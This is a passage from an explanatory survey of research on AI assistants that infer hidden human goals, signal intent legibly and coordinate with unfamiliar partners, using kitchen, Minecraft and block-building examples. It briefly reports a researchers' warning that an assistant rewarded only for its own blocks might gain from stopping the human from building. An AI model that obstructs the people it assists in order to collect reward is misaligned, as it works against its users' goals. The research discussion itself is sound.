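If *p* is the probability of onion soup, fetching onions saves an average of 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4 steps. This is more than the 2 steps saved by fetching the plate when *p* is above 0.75, and more than the 3 saved by asking when *p* is above 0.875. At 0.60, an agent should ask if it can and fetch the plate if it can't.

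Whether the agent asks also depends on the rationality parameter, β, that it assumes. After the cook's first step towards the onions, an agent that assumes β = 1 is 88% sure of onion soup, just above the threshold, so it fetches onions without asking. An agent that assumes β = 0.2 is only 60% sure after the same step, so it asks. Even if it waited until she reached the crate three steps later, it would be only 83% sure and would still do better to ask.

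An agent using the shortcut never asks. The shortcut scores the question on its own, and a question on its own only uses up a step, whichever soup is the goal, so its score is −1 at every value of *p*. Letting $C_g$ include everything the agent does afterwards doesn't help, because the agent then plans the rest of the task for each goal as if it already knew that goal. It would then learn nothing from the answer, so asking scores no better than standing still for a step.

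An agent that counts the answer properly can also work out how many steps it is worth. If the agent knows which soup the cook is making, it is guaranteed to save 4 steps. Without asking, it can save at most 2 on average at *p* = 0.60, so the answer is worth up to 2 steps. At *p* = 0.90, fetching onions already saves 3.2 steps on average, so the answer is worth only 0.8 and the agent shouldn't ask. The decision also depends on how many steps the question takes. If asking made the cook put down her knife and took 3 steps, the net saving would fall to 1, and fetching the plate would be better than asking however unsure the agent was.

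### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

When the only possible goals are two soups, they can be listed in a table. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, investigated whether an assistance game could be solved when the possible goals are as varied as people's real ones. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals, while their game has about $10^{400}$.

The environment is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human and an assistant work in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is to build a house from a collection that people designed in an earlier study. Only the human can see the house they are meant to build. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and every incorrect one loses 1 point, whoever does it. As in the kitchen, some jobs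 are safer than others. Digging the foundation takes very little knowledge of the house, while adding the final decorations takes a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant easily learned to build a known house. When the house was hidden, most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to place almost none. It helped slightly more when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training term that encouraged correct placements. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might then gain from stopping the human from building so it could place the blocks itself.

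Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks
- how much reward to expect from here on
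- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible continuations. It picks an action for the assistant, draws a human response from the network's predictions, adds both to the history and uses it to predict the house again. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. This averaging resembles the shortcut, but each simulated future includes the human's response, and the assistant's later simulated actions can depend on it. In principle, the search can therefore rate an action higher for the information it would reveal.

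Predicting each position separately makes $10^{400}$ goals manageable, since the network needs only 11,000 probabilities at a time. But separate probabilities can't express links between blocks, for example that two walls will be made of the same material when that material is still unknown. The network has to pick up such links as the history grows. In a test without the part of the network that remembers earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing to the house.

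Training also needs a simulated human, and the choice of simulation greatly affected how well the assistant performed. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Simulated humans trained purely to earn reward built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when the real people had finished 25%. Those trained purely to imitate the recordings were too slow. Combining imitation with search came closest to the real pace and generally produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with the reward-seeking simulated humans did worst.

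Paired with an imitation-based human model, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best PPO assistant built 7%. AssistanceZero also cut the human model's block actions from 200 to 158. The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with imitations of two common ways of building AI assistants, in 1,000 games with the combined human model.

| Assistant | How it learned | Human's block actions | Share of house it built |
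|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 | |
| Pretrained | Predicts the human's next action and takes it when confident | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | The same, then imitates an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it removed the others.

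This is good evidence that an agent can learn to help with a hidden goal from actions alone, even when there are far more possible goals than in a list of soups. But the participants were working towards a finished design they had already built at least once. A cook who hasn't yet decided between soup and stock would be harder to help.

### The cost of helping too early

The agent in the kitchen example runs one errand, but in a longer task an agent keeps revising its guess about the goal. A wrong guess can waste time both on useless help and on turning back. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to avoid this. The models observe a person and output several guesses about the goal, each with a probability.

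Nobody tells the model the true goal during training. It earns a reward according to how well its guesses explain what the person did:

$$\text{reward} = \sum_i q_i \log\big(P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\, P(m_i)\big) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a guess and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The first sum favours guesses that were plausible to begin with and that make the person's actions likely, as in inverse planning. The second sum, with its minus sign, is an entropy bonus that grows as the model spreads its probabilities more evenly.

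For a given list of guesses, the reward is highest when the probabilities match the posterior. Without the bonus, the model would maximize its reward by assigning 100% to its top guess. If the posterior probability of onion soup were 60%, the model would report 100%, and a helper relying on that figure would fetch onions expecting to save 4 steps, when the true average saving is 0.8.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated apartment, where the helper watched a simulated person doing chores such as setting a table and brought things it expected them to need. They measured how much faster the pair worked than the person alone. With the full method, a small model gave a speedup of 19.1%. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model could make only one guess, and to 5.2% without the entropy bonus.

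A helper can also be useless if its guesses about the goal change too often. In a simpler grid world, the person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other. Helpers guided by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup, because the models' guesses changed so often that the helpers kept switching direction and never picked anything up. The trained models, which were much smaller, gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%. The helper in the grid world chose its actions by averaging over the guesses, as the shortcut does, so these gains came from better probabilities rather than from any attempt to learn more about the goal.

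Twelve students then did four of the household tasks themselves. The trained model made them 19.7% faster on average and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Without the training, the same small model made them only 2.6% faster on average and slowed them down on two of the four tasks. On the worse of those two, they needed an average of 58 steps with its help and 47 without.

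### Staying silent until the person needs help

Sometimes an agent knows exactly what a person wants and still shouldn't act. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes, where a robot watches someone who either has a false belief, such as being wrong about where an object is, or has an unstated goal that they can't complete alone. The robot should stay silent until the problem blocks the person. In one scene, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot waits until he fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator.

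The test scores helping and silence separately. Existing models were silent in 87% to 100% of the episodes where silence was right, but they stepped in at the right time in no more than about 12% of the episodes where the person needed help. Most of this silence did not reflect a judgement about the person. One model, OneThinker, never stepped in, so it scored 100% for silence and 0% for helping, an average of 50%.

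MindClaw, a system built by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person believes those things are. It considers acting only when a mismatch between the two gets in the person's way. It stepped in on time in about 36% of the episodes that called for it and stayed silent in 99.9% of the others. Acting well proved harder than choosing when to act, and MindClaw completed the task in only 14% of episodes, compared with 4% for the best existing model. Without the two records, it did not complete the task in any episode.

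Waiting until the person is stuck is cautious, but by the time David has failed to find the apple, he has already wasted the search. The MindZero helper speeds up the task by fetching things before the person needs them, which the MindHelper test would often count as an interruption. Judging by the kitchen calculation, the agent should act early if it is fairly sure of the goal and unwanted help would do little harm, but wait if an interruption would be very disruptive or the person may well sort things out alone.

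### Helping in a way that reveals the goal

An agent can sometimes learn the goal without asking or waiting by choosing which of its errands to do first. Suppose both errands in the kitchen need doing, and the ingredient can wait. If the agent first asks which soup the cook is making and then runs both errands, it saves 3 + 2 = 5 steps. If it fetches the plate first and the cook shows which soup she is making in the meantime, it saves 2 + 4 = 6 steps without asking.

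*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a planning method. The method looks for "critical decision points", situations in which different goals call for different next actions. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients. If the robot gathers all the shared ingredients but puts nothing in the pan or the bowl, the human has to choose where the kale goes, and the robot can infer the dish from that choice.

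The robot looks four moves ahead, alternating its own actions with likely human responses. It scores each possible future on generality, meaning how many of the possible recipes its actions would still fit, and on how much it would learn about the goal. It then takes the first step towards the best-scoring future and plans again after the human moves.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method with 30 recipes and a simulated human who took turns with the robot. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any.

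| Method | How the robot chooses | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues' method | Weighs generality against what it will learn, using all past actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain | Tries to change its beliefs about the goal as much as possible | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points without history | Considers only the current situation | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | Updates its beliefs and helps with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

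The information-gain robot did badly because it took very specific actions early on, such as fetching an onion when the human was making a smoothie. Bayesian Delegation committed to noisy early guesses. Wang and colleagues designed it for cooks who act at the same time and divide up a known recipe, so Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it. Its 11 extra steps are therefore weak evidence of how it performs in its original setting.

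The researchers also ran the method on a real robot arm for two recipes, with one researcher as the human. It wasted one step on a kale and tomato smoothie and three on a nut and chocolate parfait, while the other methods wasted between seven and ten. The human described each action aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. These runs show that the method works on a physical robot, but the team hasn't yet tested it on anyone else, and other people may not behave as the recipes predict or may object to being steered.

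### Helping without inferring a goal

All of these agents need some idea of what the person might want. An alternative is to help her do more of whatever she likes. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, and Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed assistants that try to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next:

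$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about the later state *S'* from her choice of actions *A*. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about.

Suppose a trolley blocks the aisle, so the cook can reach only two of the four work stations. If we count only which stations she can reach, her empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Moving the trolley lets her reach all four and raises it to 2 bits. An assistant can tell that moving the trolley is worthwhile without a list of soups, a prior or a value for β, so it can't make a mistake caused by a list that omits her real goal.

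But empowerment gives every option the same weight, whether or not she wants it. Access to a knife she never uses counts as much as access to the pot. Empowerment also can't represent a limit, so if she keeps the freezer locked on purpose, an assistant that maximizes her options has a reason to unlock it.

The bigger problem comes when her goal is clear, because finishing a task closes options. Once the third onion is in the pot and the soup starts cooking, the onions can't be used for anything else. An assistant designed only to keep options open would have a reason to leave the third onion on the counter, even if the cook was waiting for it. Ghose and colleagues saw a similar problem when they removed the information term from their planner, although theirs isn't an empowerment method. The robot then chose actions only to stay compatible with as many recipes as possible. It predicted the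 recipe well, but it kept avoiding the specific steps the recipe needed, and the pair took longer to finish.

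## Acting so that a partner can read the intent

While an agent watches a cook, the cook also watches the agent. If its hand moves towards two jars side by side, she has to guess which one it will take before she can reach for the other. The agent can make her guess easier by changing how it moves, and she can do the same for the agent.

### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible movement, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

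*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates both definitions formally. Write ξ for the path of the hand and $C(\xi)$ for its cost, such as its length. The most predictable path from the start *s* to a known goal *g* is the cheapest one:

$$\xi_{\text{pred}} = \arg\min_{\xi:\, s \to g} C(\xi)$$

The legibility of a path that lasts until time *T* is

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

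Here $P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})$ is the probability that the observer, using inverse planning, assigns to the true goal $g^*$ after watching the path up to time *t*. The weight $f(t)$ is larger early on, so a path scores well if the observer can infer the goal from it early.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of a shelf, midway between two jars that stand 20 cm apart, and must fetch the right-hand one. The observer thinks both jars equally likely at first, then multiplies the odds on a jar by $e^{0.5}$ (a value invented for this example) for each centimetre the hand is closer to it than to the other. The straight path is 41.2 cm long, and after the first 10 cm the observer is 68% sure of the right-hand jar. If the hand instead moves diagonally for those 10 cm, ending up 6 cm to the right and 8 cm forward, and then heads straight for the jar, its path is only 1 cm longer and the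 observer is 85% sure at the same point.

Too much exaggeration makes the robot's intent harder to read. If the hand first swung 30 cm to the right, well past the jar, the calculation would give the right-hand jar a probability of over 99%. A person would more likely wonder whether the hand was reaching for either jar, a possibility the calculation leaves out. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how surprising the path can become. In the paper's studies with novice users, exaggeration within the limit made the motion significantly more legible, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and significantly reduced their confidence that they knew the robot's intent.

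People also seem to like legible motion when they have to act on it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues in which people responded to the goal they thought the robot had. Participants significantly preferred legible motion to motion that took the most efficient path or only avoided obstacles.

### Doing a task and showing it

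People make a similar change when they demonstrate a task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook washes her hands after touching the raw meat, but when she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure he sees her wash them thoroughly, so he learns that raw chicken mustn't touch the other food.

Their model assumes that a teacher imagines an observer who uses inverse planning, and then favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right answer:

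$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)$ is the probability the observer would assign to the true reward *R* after watching demonstration *j*. At α = 0 the teacher picks demonstrations at random, and a larger α makes her favour informative demonstrations more strongly.

In the main experiment, 58 people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or deducted 2 points per visit, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Everyone knew which colours were safe. Half only had to reach the goal. The others also learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

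People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose any.

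Two follow-up papers, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) and *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), report how much human learners gained. New participants watched the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged whether each colour was safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told that the demonstrator was trying to teach. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% and 77% of the time, respectively.

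Most of the gain therefore came from the demonstrator's behaviour rather than from the observer knowing about it. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, also learned the rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it.

The dangerous tiles resemble the cook's rule about her knife. If she deliberately uses every other knife on the rack while the new cook watches, he has much better reason to think this one is off limits than if she simply never touches it.

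### When each partner allows for the other

An observer who knows that someone is teaching can also learn from what the teacher doesn't do. Ho and colleagues compare this with language. If a friend says they ate "some" of the pizza, you assume there is some left, because otherwise they would have said "all". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* applies the same reasoning to an assistance game, in which a pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a pragmatic robot interprets those actions on the assumption that she chose them this way.

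In the paper's example, a human in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. A robot that assumes she is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe doesn't work out what she wants. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

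*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* reports that, with four recipes, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human made the right dish 97% of the time. The figure was 46% when the human ignored what the robot was inferring and the robot interpreted her actions on that assumption. Both figures assume a rationality parameter β of 5. At β = 1, they fall to 29% and 24% because so much of what she does is noise. All four figures were calculated with a simulated human who behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

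The human and the robot also have to give each signal the same meaning. If the human has a red button and a blue button, pressing red to ask for the red object seems natural, but pressing red to ask for the blue one would work equally well if both expected it. People tend to settle on the most obvious option, and the model doesn't explain why.

### Corrigible assistance in one round

In principle, the reasoning never ends, because the robot can allow for the human allowing for the robot, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that in some tasks it can stop after four steps. They label each step with a letter for the human or robot and a number for the depth of reasoning:

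1. H0 is a human who does the task as if she were alone.
2. R1 is a robot that assumes it is watching H0 and updates its beliefs by inverse planning.
3. H2 is a human who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her possible actions, and picks the action with the best combined result.
4. R3 is a robot that assumes it is watching H2.

Only R3 acts in the real task. It works through the other three in simulation.

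In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. They have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the next block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

Start with R1. If the human wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, the side and the top are equally good, so H0 would choose the side half the time. Let *b* be the probability that R1 gives to the wide shape beforehand. After a block at the side, it becomes

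$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the probability can't go any higher even if R1 assumes that the human never makes a mistake. When *b* is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. At *b* = 0.2 it is 1/3, so R1 still acts as if she wants the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the human puts her block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. R1 completes the tall shape whatever she does, so she has no way to correct it. A robot is called corrigible here if the human has a way to correct it.

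H2 knows that R1 will still be unsure after a block at the side but certain after one on top. This matters only if R1 is slightly noisy. The table shows H2's expected points at *b* = 0.2 if R1's own rationality parameter is 1.

| Human's block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore puts its block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, although both moves are equally good for building the tall shape. R3 can treat a block at the side as a clear signal for the wide shape, so it puts its own block at the side too and finishes the shape. This works whatever R3 believed at the start, as long as it hadn't completely ruled out either shape.

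The human can signal the goal here without setting back the task, since a block on top is as useful to the tall shape as one at the side. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever every goal has its own signal like this, R3 and H2 do as well together as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a task qualifies. The check takes about as long as solving the task with a known goal, whereas exact solutions to assistance games are usually too slow to compute while people wait.

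The guarantee applies to a human who reasons like H2 and never makes a mistake. With *b* still at 0.2, the same formulas give R3's probability for the wide shape after a block at the side as only 31% if the human's β is 1, and 71% if it is 5. All the results are calculations, with no human participants. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work tasks in which one action suits several goals.

### When the person isn't teaching

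A robot that expects to be taught can misread someone who is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human, who just heads for her destination, takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden when it sees a person take the pavement, but a literal human might have done so even if the grass were allowed.

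The opposite mistake is to interpret a pedagogic human literally. The robot then learns less from her than it could. Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never the worse of the two in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the robots that expect them, and *U* for the payoff (their $R_1$ is the pragmatic robot, not Lazarski and Fisac's R1):

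$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best possible robot for a pedagogic human. The middle one holds because a pedagogic human chooses her actions to help a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. The last holds because $R_0$ is the best possible robot for a literal human, so a robot that expects her to teach can do no better.

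The same pattern appears with the blocks. Suppose the human wants the wide shape 20% of the time, the robot knows this, and neither makes mistakes. The table shows how often they build the right shape.

| Robot | Human who teaches | Human who only builds |
|---|---|---|
| Expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
| Expects only building | 80% | 80% |

The robot that expects only building always completes the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time with either human. The robot that expects teaching makes a mistake when a human who wants the tall shape happens to put her block at the side.

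Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both learned from people who were teaching, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its failure to do better with real teachers must come from how real people differ from the model.

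Part of the reason is that not everyone taught as the pedagogic model predicts. It fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which the researchers couldn't identify.

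Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. They also gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's actions much more accurately, but the robot inferred the rewards no better.

Their proof uses a small made-up dataset, which can be restated in terms of soups. Of three cooks who want onion soup, two go to the onion crate and one to the cupboard. Of six who want tomato soup, four go to the tomato crate and two to the cupboard. Both models start with the two soups equally likely, although tomato soup is twice as common. Model A correctly has a third of each group going to the cupboard, so its estimate stays at 50–50 when a cook goes there. Model B wrongly has two thirds of the tomato cooks going to the cupboard. It predicts the cooks' actions worse, but when a cook goes to the cupboard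 it rates tomato soup as more likely, which is right for two of the three cooks who go there. Its error happens to compensate for the incorrect prior.

Milli and Dragan conclude from the tile results that a robot should interpret people literally whether or not they are teaching. They suggest putting the effort into robots that are easier to teach. A simpler robot may be better if people can predict what it will learn from them.

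Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control. The block task supports both sides. A human who knows nothing about signalling does better with the literal robot, 80% to 60%. But the literal robot will never build the wide shape, however many times she tries. With the pragmatic robot, she can get either shape every time once she has learned that a block at the side means "wide". A pragmatic robot therefore makes more sense for someone who will work with it for months than for someone who meets it once. Nobody has yet tested the block task on people, so it isn't clear how quickly they would learn the signal.

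### What legible action costs

Signals carry no penalty in the block task, but in physical work they often take time. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people and a robot shared control of the robot's movements, and the robot chose movements that showed which goal it had inferred. The average task took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91, an increase of 12%. Users' effort fell by 27% because they saw sooner that the robot had understood them, so they stopped steering. A robot that serves onions 12% more slowly may still be worth having if the cook no longer has to keep correcting it.

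For an action to be legible, the observer must also share the actor's idea of what is efficient. The bent path to the right-hand jar reveals the goal because the observer expects hands to take short routes. If she thinks the robot is steering around the steam from a pot, she learns little about the jar from the bend. The human's wait in the soup kitchen means "no spinach" only if the robot thinks that adding spinach would have been the sensible next step.

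Partners can differ in what they perceive as well as in what they consider efficient. *Show or Tell?*, a study of a cooperative teaching game, found that such differences affected teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot explicitly give way or ask when it can't make its goal clear through movement.

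## Training an agent to work with people it has never met

An agent can learn to cooperate by playing the same game with a partner over and over and keeping whatever earns reward. People can't play millions of games, so researchers have to choose a substitute partner, and the agent's habits come to fit that substitute.

### Why self-play fails with strangers

The easiest practice partner to obtain is a copy of the agent, and training this way is called self-play. Self-play has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human, but in cooperative games it tends to produce agents that work well only with copies of themselves.

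Suppose two cooks carry onions around a ring-shaped kitchen. If both go clockwise, or both go anticlockwise, they never get in each other's way. If they go in opposite directions, they meet head-on and block each other. Give them 1 point for choosing the same direction and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the probability that the agent goes clockwise. In self-play the partner has the same *p*, so the average score is

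$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Once the agent slightly favors one direction, favoring it more raises the score, so training pushes *p* all the way to 1 or 0, depending on chance. The agent then scores a perfect 1 with its copy, and its direction becomes a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both partners follow it.

Researchers can detect this problem by testing an agent with partners that were trained separately from it, a method called cross-play. Two separately trained agents will have settled on the same direction only half the time, so they score 0.5 on average. Researchers can't predict this from the agents' self-play scores.

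Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain why the same training works in competitive games. Each player keeps earning reward for finding new ways to exploit the other, so both keep encountering new situations. But once two cooperating copies find a convention, they have no reason to try another, so neither ever meets a partner who follows a different one.

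Some conventions are much harder for a person to guess than a direction. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean the partner's newest card was playable.

### The first test with people

Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked kitchens to test how such agents do with human partners. They recorded pairs of people playing together online and kept between 12 and 17 games for each of the five layouts. They split each layout's recordings in two and trained one program on each half to choose the action a person would, a method called behaviour cloning. One program became a practice partner, and the other, called the human proxy, took the place of people in tests.

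These imitations sometimes walked into each other endlessly, so the researchers made them act at random after three timesteps in the same position. In three layouts, most imitations scored about as well as an average person when each was paired with a copy of itself, but they scored significantly lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The main comparison used agents that learned with PPO, the standard trial-and-error method, and differed in who they practised with.

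| Agent | Practice partner | Result with the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Struggled to match the imitation agent |
| Population | Two other agents learning alongside it | Struggled to match the imitation agent |
| Imitation | None, since it only copies recorded play | Usually between the self-play and human-aware agents |
| Human-aware | The imitation agent | Clearly better than self-play or population |
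| Reference | The human proxy itself | Best, because it had practised with its test partner |

The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves and much worse with the proxy. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the proxy plays worse than a trained agent. But the reference agent did far better with the same proxy, so most of the drop came from poor coordination.

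The human-aware agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the imitation partner. When the researchers paired it with a competent imitation partner from the start, it often learned to let its partner do all the work.

Carroll and colleagues also tried planning in two of the layouts. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took one step, and planned again. It did very well with a copy of itself but badly with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed a partner that moved at full speed. A planner that had the proxy's exact policy did well. One that had the other imitation program's policy kept getting stuck in loops, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness to make planning feasible. The learning agent did better than this planner when its model of its partner was only approximate.

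In the user study, 60 people each played all five layouts with a self-play, population or human-aware agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than either. In some layouts, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of people did.

The advantage was smaller than with the proxy and depended partly on which games the researchers counted. They left out 41 in which the person did nothing, the recording was too short, or the person seemed to be testing the agent, for example by standing in its way. With those games included, the human-aware agent still did significantly better than the population agent, but its lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

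Carroll and colleagues think people narrowed the gap by adapting, since the proxy couldn't learn during a game. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when the human was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of that corner. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and collided with people until the person gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the pot, but tended to follow the human's route when carrying onions.

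The imitation partner may have helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens and seeing whether self-play then works. Jha and colleagues later ran a very similar test.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that the agent can't rely on an arbitrary convention. They illustrated the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

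A self-play agent settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 and scores 1 with its copy. When it is paired with a separately trained agent that settled on one of the nine at random, the two match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Both would do much better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but a method that maximizes the self-play score would never choose it.

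Other-play finds this lever by relabelling the game. A relabelling φ swaps states, observations and actions in a way that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as exchanging two of the levers that pay 1. If Φ is the set of all such relabellings, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where *J* is the expected total reward, as before. In practice, the two copies play each training game under different random relabellings. If the partner's policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelling turns it into any of the nine with equal probability, so aiming for lever 3 earns only 0.11. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same.

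In the ring kitchen, the relevant relabelling is a mirror image that swaps clockwise and anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise then gets an anticlockwise partner half the time. If the cooks have to commit to a direction at the same moment, no policy averages more than 0.5. If they can watch each other, a policy that responds to the partner's direction can do better, and other-play favours it.

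Other-play makes strong assumptions about the partner. Hu and colleagues prove that it is the best choice when the partner's designer also uses it and neither side can attach meaning to labels. But people do attach meaning to labels. If ten real levers stood in a row, many people would probably pull the first or the middle one. Cooks in a restaurant may already have a rule about which way to walk. Other-play deliberately ignores these cues, which the person may be relying on.

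The designer also has to supply the relabellings, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a sequence of agents, each learning to respond to the one before it, and report competitive results in Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, including a bot that plays like a human. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that several policies can tie for best under other-play, so two designers may still produce incompatible agents unless they share a rule for breaking ties.

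In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi tests, agents trained with other-play scored higher than self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners. They also scored higher on average with human players, although Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

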